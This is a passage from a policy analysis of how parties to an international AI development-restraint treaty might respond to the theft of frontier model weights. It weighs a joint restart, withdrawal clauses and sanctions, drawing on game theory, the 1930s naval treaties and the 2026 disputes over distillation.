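In the last row of the table, fear of a catastrophic race lowers the threshold to 0.25 even after a theft. This is encouraging only if the parties share that fear, and they may not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

Fear can also make the threat to race empty, which the formula does not account for. If mutual racing is worth −10 and restraining alone is worth 0, a party that sees the other resume does better by continuing to restrain. The other party can therefore race without retaliation and receive 6 in every period, more than it got from mutual restraint, and no discount factor is high enough to deter it.

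Gan proves a version of this result for his model, in which a country that discovers a secret advance will restart only if it prefers racing to waiting. In one of his scenarios, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather wait than take that risk, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower from advancing in secret. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable.

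The threshold of 0.25 therefore holds only if restraining alone is worse than −10. It could be, since one careless developer might cause a catastrophe for everyone. But that developer would suffer too, so resuming alone would be worth less than 6. If T fell below R, neither party would want to leave as long as the other stayed. Fear of AI itself thus protects an agreement best when parties believe that a single racer is dangerous, and may make the agreement easier to exploit if they think only a contest between two racers is dangerous.

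The formula also assumes that each party expects the other to stay. Suppose instead that both must decide simultaneously, soon after a theft, and that if both stay they will stay for good. With δ = 0.7 and R repaired to 3, staying is worth 10 if the other party stays and 2.3 if it leaves. Leaving is worth 8.3 if the other stays and 3.3 if it leaves too. A party should therefore stay only if it thinks the other is at least 37.5% likely to stay. Before the theft, about 17% would have been enough, so the repaired agreement can survive, but only if each party is roughly twice as confident that the other will stay.

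### If every theft ends the agreement

Parties might be tempted to make their limits conditional on there being no theft, so that any theft releases everyone. Suppose that a theft occurs with probability q in each period and that the parties race forever afterwards. Let W be the amount by which membership is worth more than permanent racing. A party gains R − P in the current period, and the agreement survives into the next one with probability 1 − q, so

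W = (R − P) + δ(1 − q)W, which gives W = (R − P)/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

A party that resumes alone gains T − P over permanent racing, once. It therefore stays if W is at least T − P, which simplifies to

δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.4.

If q = 0.2, δ must be at least 0.5. Parties with δ = 0.7 meet this condition and would keep their promises until a theft occurred. But the agreement's expected life is 1/q, or five periods, and its chance of surviving ten periods is about 11%. If a period is a year, five years is far too short for the halt MIRI has in mind, which could take decades. An expected life of 20 years would require a theft rate of 5% a year.

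The rule also leaves the parties worse off. With δ = 0.7 and no thefts, W is 10. If thefts occur at a rate of 0.2 and each one ends the agreement, W falls to 6.8. If the parties instead respond to the first theft by restoring R to 3 and continuing the agreement, and later thefts do no further damage, W is 8.9.

What the parties do after one theft also depends on what they expect to happen after the next. Suppose their response has restored R to 3, so that the threshold is 0.6, but everyone believes that another theft would end the agreement. If δ = 0.7 and q = 0.2, then δ(1 − q) is 0.56, which is below the threshold, so the parties leave now. They would stay only if the chance of such a theft were below about 14% per period. If the parties don't expect the response to be repeated after the next theft, it can therefore fail even though it repairs enough of the damage from this one.

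### Punishing the parties for an outsider's act

Cartels face a related problem. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) considers firms that agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. If the price drops, a rival may have cheated by producing more, or customers may have bought less.

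Green and Porter showed that cooperation can survive this uncertainty if the firms start a price war whenever the price falls low enough, then return to cooperating after a set time. In their equilibrium, no firm cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand, and the firms know this. They still have to fight it, because if they ignored low prices, each firm could overproduce and blame weak demand.

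A price war deters cheating because cheating makes low prices more likely. This reasoning does not justify suspending an AI agreement's limits after every theft, because an outsider's theft may have nothing to do with whether the parties kept their promises. If the parties resume development in response to such a theft, they all lose the benefits of restraint, and none has less reason to cheat. In the game above, by contrast, a party sets off the grim trigger by its own choice, so it can avoid the punishment.

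The comparison with cartels is closer if a party can affect the chance of a theft. A government that lets its companies neglect security makes theft more likely, and it may do so more readily if everyone shares the harm. Penalizing that government gives it a reason to improve security, while ending the agreement also punishes careful parties. The comparison is closest when nobody can tell whether an outsider acted alone, because a party might have passed on the weights or staged the theft. Parties could then exploit a policy of forgiving every reported theft, as cartel members could exploit a policy of forgiving every low price.

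Even then, Green and Porter's result favours a limited punishment over a permanent one. In the game before the theft, with δ = 0.7, a single period of racing would deter a party that was sure to be caught, because the party gains 2 by resuming alone and loses 3 in the next period, a loss worth 2.1 today.

But AI development is harder to reverse than a price war. Firms can raise their prices again, whereas parties that have raced for a year still have more capable models and the knowledge of how to build them. Those models are also more valuable to the next thief. Returning to the old limits would not restore the old payoff of 4, so even a short suspension does more harm than it would in the payoff model.

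### A test for the four responses

Resuming together, sanctioning the thief, containing the stolen model and absorbing the loss all face the same test: once the response is in place, does each party still do better by staying than by resuming alone? In the game, the answer is yes if

δ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

where R, T and P are the payoffs after both the theft and the response, and q is the chance per period that a later theft ends the agreement. A response can pass by making restraint more valuable, by making a solo restart less attractive, or by making the agreement less likely to end at the next theft. It must also leave the parties able to punish real cheating, and make it visible to each of them that the others intend to stay.

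The burden that a response places on the parties reduces the value of restraint. Suppose a measure raises R from 2 to 3 but lowers each party's payoff by 0.5 per period. The net value of restraint is then 2.5 and the threshold is 0.7, so parties with δ = 0.7 are indifferent between staying and leaving, even if q is zero. If the measure lowered their payoffs any further, they would leave. In an agreement with many members, the condition has to hold for every party whose departure would make the others leave, including the least patient.

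A response that would eventually repair enough of the damage can still come too late to keep the parties in the agreement. If R stays at 2 for one period before the response raises it to 3, a party with δ = 0.7 gets 9 by staying and 8.33 by leaving, so it stays. If the response takes two periods to work, staying is worth only 8.30, and the party narrowly prefers to leave.

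## Should the parties resume development together?

A joint restart would let the parties build a better model than the stolen one. It would also bring back some of the danger they signed the agreement to avoid. The size of both effects depends on what they resume, which could range from slightly more of one kind of training to development without any limits.

### What the parties could resume

At one extreme, the parties could end the agreement and let every state and company train what it likes. This would return them to an open race, where a copied model loses its lead within months.

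They could instead raise the cap on training by a fixed amount. Finke imagines an agreement loosening through a series of gradual increases. After a theft, though, a small increase would achieve little. If the parties raised Scher and colleagues' 10^24 FLOP cap fivefold, they could roughly match the training compute of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from 2025, but would probably still have nothing better than the stolen model. To build a better one from scratch, they would need full frontier training runs, and a cap that allowed those would restrain very little.

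The parties would gain more by loosening the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. They have the same weights as the thief and probably far more chips, so they could pull ahead without training a new model from scratch.

In a joint project, the parties would develop AI together at a pace they choose, while everyone else stays under the original limits. Finke reports that Scher and colleagues make a cautious, globally monitored joint project one of the conditions for ending their agreement. Such a project would let the parties overtake the thief without racing each other. But Finke warns that it might need unprecedented coordination, and that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single state. The United States and China could hardly set one up in the few months after a theft unless they had planned it beforehand. A joint project would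 also give staff from both countries access to the same weights, which increases the number of people a spy could recruit.

The parties could also resume for defensive work only, such as training a model to find and repair software flaws. Much of this work needs no change to the limits, because the parties can already run existing models on it and, under the MIRI draft, could train new ones with up to 10^24 FLOP if the monitors approve. A higher limit for defence alone would be hard to police, because attackers could use the same model to find flaws to exploit. Inspectors can count the FLOP in a training run much more easily than they can tell how the developer will use the resulting model.

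### The legal routes

If all the parties want to resume, they can do so legally, because Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, allows a treaty to end at any time if all its parties consent. Raising a limit could be easier than ending the treaty. Scher and colleagues would allow changes to the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and they deliberately keep the number of states that must approve a change small. At first, the United States and China could change the thresholds between themselves.

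The legal difficulties begin when one party wants to resume development and the others don't. The simplest way for that party to leave the agreement is a withdrawal clause for "extraordinary events", like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that clause, each state decides for itself whether such events have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of its country. Finke rates these clauses high for preserving sovereignty but low for accuracy (how well they track the real danger) and verifiability (how clearly everyone can tell that the condition holds).

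If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A party that still wants to leave can invoke Article 62, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. A theft would hardly qualify, because anyone negotiating an AI agreement today can foresee one.

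A theft also does not clearly transform the parties' remaining obligations. The parties benefit less from a promise not to train above 10^24 FLOP, but the promise still requires the same thing of them. Finke's example of a change that might qualify was an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. A thief has at first only caught up with them, so the legal argument grows stronger as the thief gets closer to a better model of its own.

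### Four months' notice or twelve

Withdrawal clauses usually require notice, and the notice period varies widely. Finke lists three months for New START (the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia), twelve months for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and two years for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

The MIRI draft sets the period at twelve months and requires the departing state's chip clusters to be removed or disabled. Finke recommends four months, with no such condition. They differ because the MIRI terms are meant to keep a departing state from becoming a new danger, while Finke wants a party to be able to keep up with an outsider. Under the MIRI terms, a government that wants to train a bigger model therefore gains nothing by leaving.

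In Finke's scenario, an outsider that was well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The parties should have time to stay ahead, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A party that gives four months' notice when building starts would be free to act when the outsider is ready to train. That notice period is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

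A theft upsets this timing because the outsider reaches the frontier before it has built anything. The parties may not know about the theft, since a copied file is much easier to hide than a data centre under construction. If they discover it six months later, the notice period starts six months late.

But Finke's reasoning still partly applies. A thief with few chips has to build or rent a large cluster before it can train a successor, and that may take four months or more. If the thief already has the chips, the result depends on what the parties are allowed to do during the notice period.

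In the earlier illustration, a thief with 20,000 chips uses the stolen model to double the speed of its research. The thief needs four months for research and four months for the final training run, so it passes the frozen frontier eight months after the theft. If the parties also need four months for research but can put 200,000 chips into the final run, that run takes them about twelve days.

| Terms for resuming | Parties' new model if they discover the theft at once | If they discover it after three months |
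|---|---|---|
| Joint decision, no notice | 4.4 months after the theft | 7.4 months |
| Four months' notice, research allowed meanwhile | 4.4 months | 7.4 months |
| Four months' notice, research banned meanwhile | 8.4 months | 11.4 months |
| Twelve months' notice, research banned meanwhile | 16.4 months | 19.4 months |

Finke assumes an agreement that caps computation but does not restrict research. On these numbers, four months' notice does not delay the parties, because they do the research while they wait. In an agreement that also bans frontier research, as the MIRI draft does, four months is already slightly too long. The last row makes the MIRI terms look better than they are, since a state that left under them would have no large clusters to train on.

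Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the parties think it matters who builds superintelligence first. If superintelligence would be fatal no matter who built it, a party gains no safety by building it before the thief does, and a quick exit only adds another dangerous project. A party that mainly fears a hostile state with better AI would want Finke's four months, or less. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

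### What the parties would gain

The best argument for resuming is that a stolen model loses value as the frontier advances. If the parties returned to the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, they would be about seven points ahead of an unimproved copy after six months. A thief that expected this would have less reason to steal, because the stolen model would keep it at the frontier for months rather than the years it would have under a freeze.

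The parties might also handle the next models more carefully than the thief would. They have inspectors, registered data centres and some experience of working together, and the thief may have none of these. If someone will pass the frontier within a year anyway, there is a reasonable case for the parties to resume development so that the least cautious developer does not get there first.

But resuming development would not stop the copies the thief is already running. A group that wants the model for cyberattacks or for help with a pathogen can use it just as well after the parties have built a better one. Better models might help the parties defend themselves, but they would arrive months after the first attacks.

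### What they would give up

Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and argue that no government should accept a risk of that size. If parties that signed an agreement for this reason resumed development because of a theft, they would be accepting the risk again even though the theft had not reduced it. The theft doesn't mean that anyone has learned to control more capable systems. As Finke reports, Scher and colleagues would want to see "strong misuse and proliferation controls" before relaxing the limits, and parties whose best model has just been stolen evidently don't have them.

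If the parties haven't fixed the weakness that let the thief in, the thief can return for the next model, which would undermine the lead that resuming development is supposed to restore. Six months of resumed development would then give the thief another seven points on the index at almost no cost.

A rule that theft leads to resumption would also give the wrong people the power to end the agreement. An outsider that wanted the parties to race could start the race with one successful break-in. The companies that guard the weights would profit if the limits were lifted. Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax an agreement, regardless of its intent. They could meet this one by neglecting their security. A government that wanted to leave could do the same, or could arrange a leak and blame it on foreign hackers.

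The parties could reduce this temptation by excluding the developer that lost the weights from any increase in the limits. That would be awkward if that developer were also the most capable, because the parties would need its help to get ahead of the thief.

### How the naval powers raised their limit in 1938

Britain, France and the United States signed the second London Naval Treaty on 25 March 1936. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches, according to the text reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Japan had refused to join, and began building bigger battleships in the 1930s.

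The gun limit was to rise automatically to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington treaty had not accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the limit rose. Britain still used 14-inch guns on its 1937 ships because the Admiralty had to order the guns by late 1936, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site. The United States was on a slightly later schedule and could fit the larger guns.

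The tonnage limits did not rise automatically. Under Article 25, the escalator clause, a party could depart from them if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded them. The party had to tell the others exactly what it intended and why. All the parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures to a minimum. After three months, each was free to act unless they had agreed otherwise. A U.S. State Department telegram describes a British plan to urge Japan not to provoke use of the clause "and so bring the whole Treaty system to the ground".

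Japan began building the battleship *Yamato* in great secrecy on 4 November 1937. On 5 February 1938 the three governments asked Tokyo for explicit assurances that reports of oversized ships were false. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that without those assurances the governments would "resume their liberty of action" (Hansard, 1938). Japan declined to give details. It replied that its silence did not prove it was building such ships, and that it would have to change its plans if the other powers built more, according to Papers Past's *Details Refused*.

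The parties strongly suspected a breach by an outsider but had little proof. Hull (1938), the American secretary of state, conceded in a telegram on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one. In a later telegram, he suggested saying that Japan's refusal left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports. Britain and the United States invoked the clause on 31 March. France said it would not do so for the present, as long as no other continental European power exceeded the limits, according to The China Mail's *Bigger Battleships* (1938).

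The American government wanted no new limit. When talks opened in London on 12 April, the French delegate warned that having no limit would encourage other European navies to build. Kennedy, the American ambassador, reported that the British argued any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. On 3 May Hull gave way and offered 45,000 tons as the lowest figure he could accept.

Britain wanted about 40,000 tons, partly because its home dockyards could not take ships more than 110 feet wide. Hull told the ambassador to offer either 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns or complete freedom for everyone.

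The three governments signed a protocol on 30 June 1938 that raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Britain announced it would keep to 40,000 tons for the time being and signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day, according to Hansard (1938). Italy joined on 2 December, as UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) records.

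The United States used the extra tonnage for its *Iowa* class. Britain started two ships of about 40,550 tons in mid-1939 and never finished them. By then Hitler had renounced Germany's naval agreement with Britain. On 3 September 1939, Britain suspended all its treaty obligations because it was at war (U.S. State Department, 1939), 14 months after the new ceiling took effect.

The escalator clause did for its parties what a theft clause would need to do. It let them loosen one limit while keeping another, and their agreement lasted until a war broke out for reasons unrelated to battleship tonnage. The Americans had demanded complete freedom, but they settled for a fixed ceiling because the British persisted and the parties had a duty to consult. However, the party with the fewest constraints chose that ceiling, and the others had to accept it or have no ceiling at all.

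The clause did not restrain Japan. *Yamato* entered service in December 1941 at about 64,000 tons, with 18.1-inch guns. The parties had badly underestimated it. According to an essay at NavWeaps, the British, French and German naval attachés in Tokyo had expected about 45,000 tons, and an American naval intelligence bulletin still gave 40,000 in August 1944. Parties to an AI agreement could make a similar mistake if they raised a cap to match what they believed a thief was building.

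The naval powers also had more time. *Yamato* took four years to build, so three months of consultation was a short delay. If a thief needs eight months to pass the frontier, the same consultation would take up more than a third of that time. A bigger battleship also posed no danger to the country that built it, whereas the parties to an AI agreement would fear that a more capable model could endanger them.

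### The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States responded very differently to a threat from third states in 2002, when it withdrew from its 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union restricting defences against long-range missiles. The treaty had no end date, but either side could withdraw over extraordinary events. President George W. Bush said that the treaty stood in the way of protecting Americans from "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", as Finke recounts. He also cited how much the world had changed since the Soviet collapse.

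Neither reason was an accusation that Russia had cheated. Bush could rely on attacks that had not happened, whereas the 1936 clause required a country outside the treaty to have at least authorised a forbidden ship. The United States did not have to negotiate a smaller departure or a new ceiling. The treaty with Russia had only two sides, so the US withdrawal ended it.

A government could give similar reasons after a weight theft. If an AI agreement copied the 1972 treaty's wording, a party could cite the theft, or even the prospect of one, and leave without showing that the thief was close to building anything better. Under the 1936 wording, the party would at least have to state how far it meant to depart from the agreement and spend three months hearing objections.

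The missile treaty also suggests a risk in resuming development only for defensive work. The treaty restricted defences, yet Finke describes its limits as giving up a potential military advantage over the other side. A country that can stop incoming missiles has less to fear from using its own. Similarly, a party that trained a powerful model to protect its networks might alarm the other parties more than the thief.

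### When the threat to resume is credible

Parties might promise to resume development together if frontier weights are stolen, hoping that the promise deters thieves and they never have to carry it out. The promise has little effect on a small state or criminal group that only wants the model for cyberattacks, but it matters more to a state that hopes to stay at the frontier.

A threat to resume development can deter a state from stealing weights only if that state believes the parties would carry it out. In Gan's model, a country restarts only if it prefers racing to waiting. So the more firmly the parties say that racing could end in catastrophe, the less a thief will expect them to race over one stolen file. The parties have less to lose from a small, reversible step, such as a higher limit on further training, so a threat to take one is easier to believe.

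The parties also have to be able to restart development. After several years of a research ban, their teams may have scattered and their methods may be out of date. They could keep a reserve of staff and chips ready, but each could then break out of the agreement faster, which would give the others more reason to worry about cheating.

Japan's behaviour suggests that a credible threat can still fail. The escalator clause had been public for about a year when Tokyo ordered *Yamato* in March 1937, and Britain and the United States later carried out the threat. Japan did not expect to match its rivals in numbers, but according to NavWeaps, its navy minister had told the Diet in secret testimony that building without treaty limits would give it an advantage that made equal numbers unnecessary. Japan therefore expected to gain more from building freely than it would lose if its rivals did the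 same.

Threatening to loosen the limits if the thief starts training a more capable model would probably work better than threatening to loosen them in response to the theft itself. By the time the parties discover a theft, the thief has the weights, and resuming development cannot take them back. If the threat is tied to further training, the thief still has something to lose. The parties would also have a better reason to carry it out, because waiting would be more dangerous once that training had begun. A party that wanted an excuse to leave could not get one by staging a break-in. It would need evidence of a large training run abroad, which the other parties' intelligence services could check.

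## Can sanctions deter or punish the thief?

Sanctions would punish the thief while leaving the parties' limits in place. The parties could ban exports to the thief, freeze its assets, shut it out of their banks and markets, and penalise anyone who helps it. Sanctions can't retrieve a copied file, but they can deter the next theft, change what the thief does with the model, or reassure each party that the others mean to keep the agreement.

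Sanctions can reassure the parties to an agreement, deter theft, or change the thief's conduct, and each aim calls for different measures. If the United States and China jointly froze a few officials' foreign bank accounts within days of a theft, the thief would hardly notice, but each party would see the other defending the agreement. Deterring a government takes much larger losses, and changing its conduct takes sanctions that the parties are willing to lift if it complies.

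### The distillation campaigns

No government has had to respond publicly to a theft of frontier weights, so the nearest real case is distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reported that outsiders were extracting their models' abilities on a large scale. Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges with Claude to more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts used by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

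The White House responded in April with a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". The administration promised to share information with companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold the culprits accountable. The State Department sent Beijing a formal protest, and the Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander". Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought the promised steps were reasonable but too weak to stop the campaigns, and likened them to the measures that had failed during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft.

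In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) supported sanctions for the fraud but not for distillation itself, which most of the industry practises. He also warned that stopping the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress without ending it.

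On 8 September three US security agencies published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed many of the American models the companies had used. They judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web) points out that this is a weaker charge than government direction. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a common practice. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the allegations as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

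### What Washington has done about them

Penalties have come much more slowly than accusations. In April the House Committee on Foreign Affairs voted 43–0 for the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, and in June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered it as an amendment to another bill. As introduced, Huizenga's bill would create a public list of attackers, require a decision on whether to restrict exports to them, and allow the president to freeze their American assets. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to affect "very few additional people and entities" (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In October members of both parties proposed a second bill, under which a federal standards agency would write guidance on distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

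The administration already had the power to act. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Officials held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Washington had still not listed any Chinese model developer over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

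The US government did take other steps that autumn. In October it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, which China's commerce ministry condemned in a statement carried in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In November it restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. It also blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the data-centre firm Megaspeed, but on suspicion of diverting chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

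Some of this pressure seems to be working. People familiar with the companies' plans told Reuters that Z.AI had missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. They also said that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But technical defences and chip limits make the conduct harder whether or not anyone fears punishment. The defences would not stop a thief from using a stolen file, because the thief no longer needs the owner's servers. Chip limits would still physically limit the thief's ability to run it.

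There is less evidence on whether punishment deters, because nobody has yet imposed any for distillation. Accusations and threats alone have not stopped it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

Z.AI's history is more discouraging. The Commerce Department put the company, also known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. According to the three agencies, it had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The listing was for something else, so it gave Z.AI no particular reason to avoid distillation, and it meant Washington had already used one of its main penalties.

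### How the theft of weights would differ

Copying a weight file takes only hours or days, so by the time the parties threaten sanctions, they can only try to influence what comes next, such as further training, publication or a sale to another outsider. Distillation continues for months, so a government can demand that it stop while it is still under way.

Distillation takes millions of requests, which leave records on the victim's machines, while stealing weights could take a single transfer that may leave few traces. A thief that doubts anyone can prove its guilt has less to fear from sanctions. But governments could agree more easily that a theft of weights was wrong, because few would defend breaking into a data centre. Distillation is harder to condemn because many companies do it, and American developers trained their models on other people's text, which helps China accuse Washington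 of a double standard.

Laws written against distillation may not cover theft. The findings in Huizenga's bill mention stolen model weights, but the bill's definition of an attack depends on "querying" a model, meaning sending it requests. A hacker who copied the weights without querying the model might fall outside that definition.

In the distillation dispute, the United States accuses companies from China, which would have to lead an agreement like MIRI's with it. A theft by an outsider would also put the two countries on the same side. Few countries could withstand losing access to both economies, so a joint threat would be much stronger than one from the United States alone.

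### A plan in three phases

Just Security's article sets out the most detailed plan for punishing distillers. The plan would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, so that American exporters would need licences that the government would normally refuse. The legal threshold is low, since officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens US security or foreign policy interests. The plan would exempt talks about AI safety. Parties to a restraint agreement would need the same exemption if they wanted to negotiate with a thief about its use of the model.

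In the second phase, the president would declare a national emergency over the misappropriation of American AI. An executive order would bar US cloud companies from supplying the listed labs with computing power for training. It would also let the government freeze the assets of executives and engineers who took part, and of the firms that ran the fraudulent accounts. Other measures would limit the labs' access to American investors and label the labs military companies.

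If the labs still didn't change their conduct, the third phase would freeze all their assets under US jurisdiction and ban nearly all dealings with them. The ban would automatically cover any company they owned at least half of. The United States would also threaten foreign cloud providers and chip smugglers with the same sanctions if they kept serving the labs.

The plan is gradual because it aims to change behaviour. Immediate full sanctions would invite retaliation and leave Washington with little more to threaten. At each step, officials would state what the labs must do to get relief, such as making verifiable commitments to end the campaigns and dismantling the networks of false accounts.

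The author concedes that sanctions have several weaknesses. Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. The Commerce Department had a rule to close that gap, but Washington suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Sanctions would also disrupt businesses and governments that rely on Chinese AI. China could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals, and the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths itself.

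China showed in June how it might do this. The Pentagon had added more Chinese firms to its list of military companies, one of the tools in the plan's second phase, and several threatened to sue, according to The National's *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations* (2026). About two weeks later, Beijing barred exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American companies, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson linking the ban to the Pentagon's list.

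The plan's biggest weakness in responding to a weight theft is that it is slow. US authorities opened their investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and blacklisted its affiliates in November 2026. The thief in the earlier illustration needed eight months to pass the frozen frontier. Parties that started with the mildest penalty and waited to see its effect might still be in the second phase when the thief finished its new model.

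### Why relief can weaken deterrence

A thief that weighs costs and benefits will steal if the gain is larger than the expected penalty. If G is the gain, C the total cost of the sanctions and p the chance that the parties identify the thief and carry out their threat, sanctions deter the theft only if

pC > G.

Suppose that a model is worth $10 billion to a government and that sanctions would cost it $3 billion a year. If punishment is certain, four years of sanctions are enough, because they cost $12 billion. If the chance is only one in two, the total has to exceed $20 billion, which takes seven years. (This ignores the tendency of governments to care less about later costs, which would make the required period longer still.)

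Suppose the parties lift the sanctions after two years because the thief agrees to stop training the model. The sanctions have cost the thief $6 billion, but it keeps the stolen weights, which are worth up to $10 billion. Future thieves will see that stealing weights can be profitable despite sanctions. Just Security's plan has less of this problem, because a lab that stops distilling loses access to its rivals' newer models.

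The parties could deal with this by splitting the penalty in two. One part would punish the theft itself and last a fixed number of years, whatever the thief did afterwards. They would lift the other, heavier part if the thief accepted inspections and did no further training. They could also suspend measures for short periods instead of repealing them. China does this with the export controls it placed on 16 American entities in April 2025. In November 2026 it extended their suspension by only two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), so it can bring them back quickly.

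Deterring theft also affects whether the parties stay in the agreement. In the repeated game, a partly repaired agreement survived only if the chance of another theft ending it was below about 14% per period. A threat of sanctions that cut that chance from 20% to 10% would therefore be enough to keep the parties in.

### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, 2007) is the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed. It covers 174 sanctions campaigns, mostly from the twentieth century, and rates 204 outcomes because some campaigns had several goals or phases. Each outcome gets a score from 1 to 4 for how far the target met the demand and another from 1 to 4 for how much sanctions contributed. The book counts an outcome as a success if the product of the two scores is at least 9. By that standard, 34% succeeded.

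Sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases when the sanctioning countries sought a modest change of policy, but in only 31% when they tried to weaken a target's military capability. Demanding that a government abandon a stolen frontier model would probably be closer to the second kind of case, at least if the government saw the model as important to its security.

Pape (1997) thought even these figures were much too generous. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* re-examined the 40 successes among 115 cases in an earlier edition of the book and accepted only five. In 18 of the others, he argued, the target had given way to military force. In eight the target had never made the concession, six were ordinary trade disputes and three were impossible to judge. Elliott replied that Pape's standard was too strict because it credited sanctions only when they worked alone. The dispute matters here because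 the parties might combine sanctions with sabotage or the threat of force. If the combination worked, Hufbauer and colleagues could count it as a success for sanctions, but Pape would not.

Both counts miss most threats that worked without being carried out, because a state that never starts a forbidden project rarely appears in a list of sanctions cases. Miller (2014) tried to measure this deterrent effect for nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, using data on countries from 1950 to 2000. In the late 1970s, Congress made the American threat more credible by passing laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring sensitive nuclear technology. Miller found that states dependent on the United States for trade or security then became less likely to start weapons programmes. Sanctions had a poor record against programmes already under way, largely because the states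 still willing to start one had little to lose from sanctions.

South Korea and Taiwan show why dependence matters. Both began working towards nuclear weapons before those laws, both relied on the United States for their defence, and both gave way to American pressure. Other interests can undermine the threat of sanctions. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, then resumed it in 1981 because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

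Miller's findings suggest that a standing threat of sanctions could deter many possible weight thieves, especially if both the United States and China made the threat. The comparison with nuclear proliferation is weaker in one respect, because a nuclear programme takes years, during which foreign intelligence services may discover it and its leaders can reconsider. A government can order a theft in secret and have the weights before anyone objects, so other governments soon have to stop something already under way, which is harder than preventing it from starting.

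Training a more capable successor is more like starting a nuclear programme, because it takes months and needs a large cluster that others may notice. The heavier, conditional part of the penalty would therefore be more likely to work than the fixed part, even against a thief that had escaped or absorbed the latter.

Huizenga's bill lacks the firmness that Miller credits for the success of the nuclear laws. Under the bill as introduced, the president "may" freeze assets but is not required to, which leaves room for the kind of hesitation that kept DeepSeek off the Entity List in June.

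### North Korea after 2006

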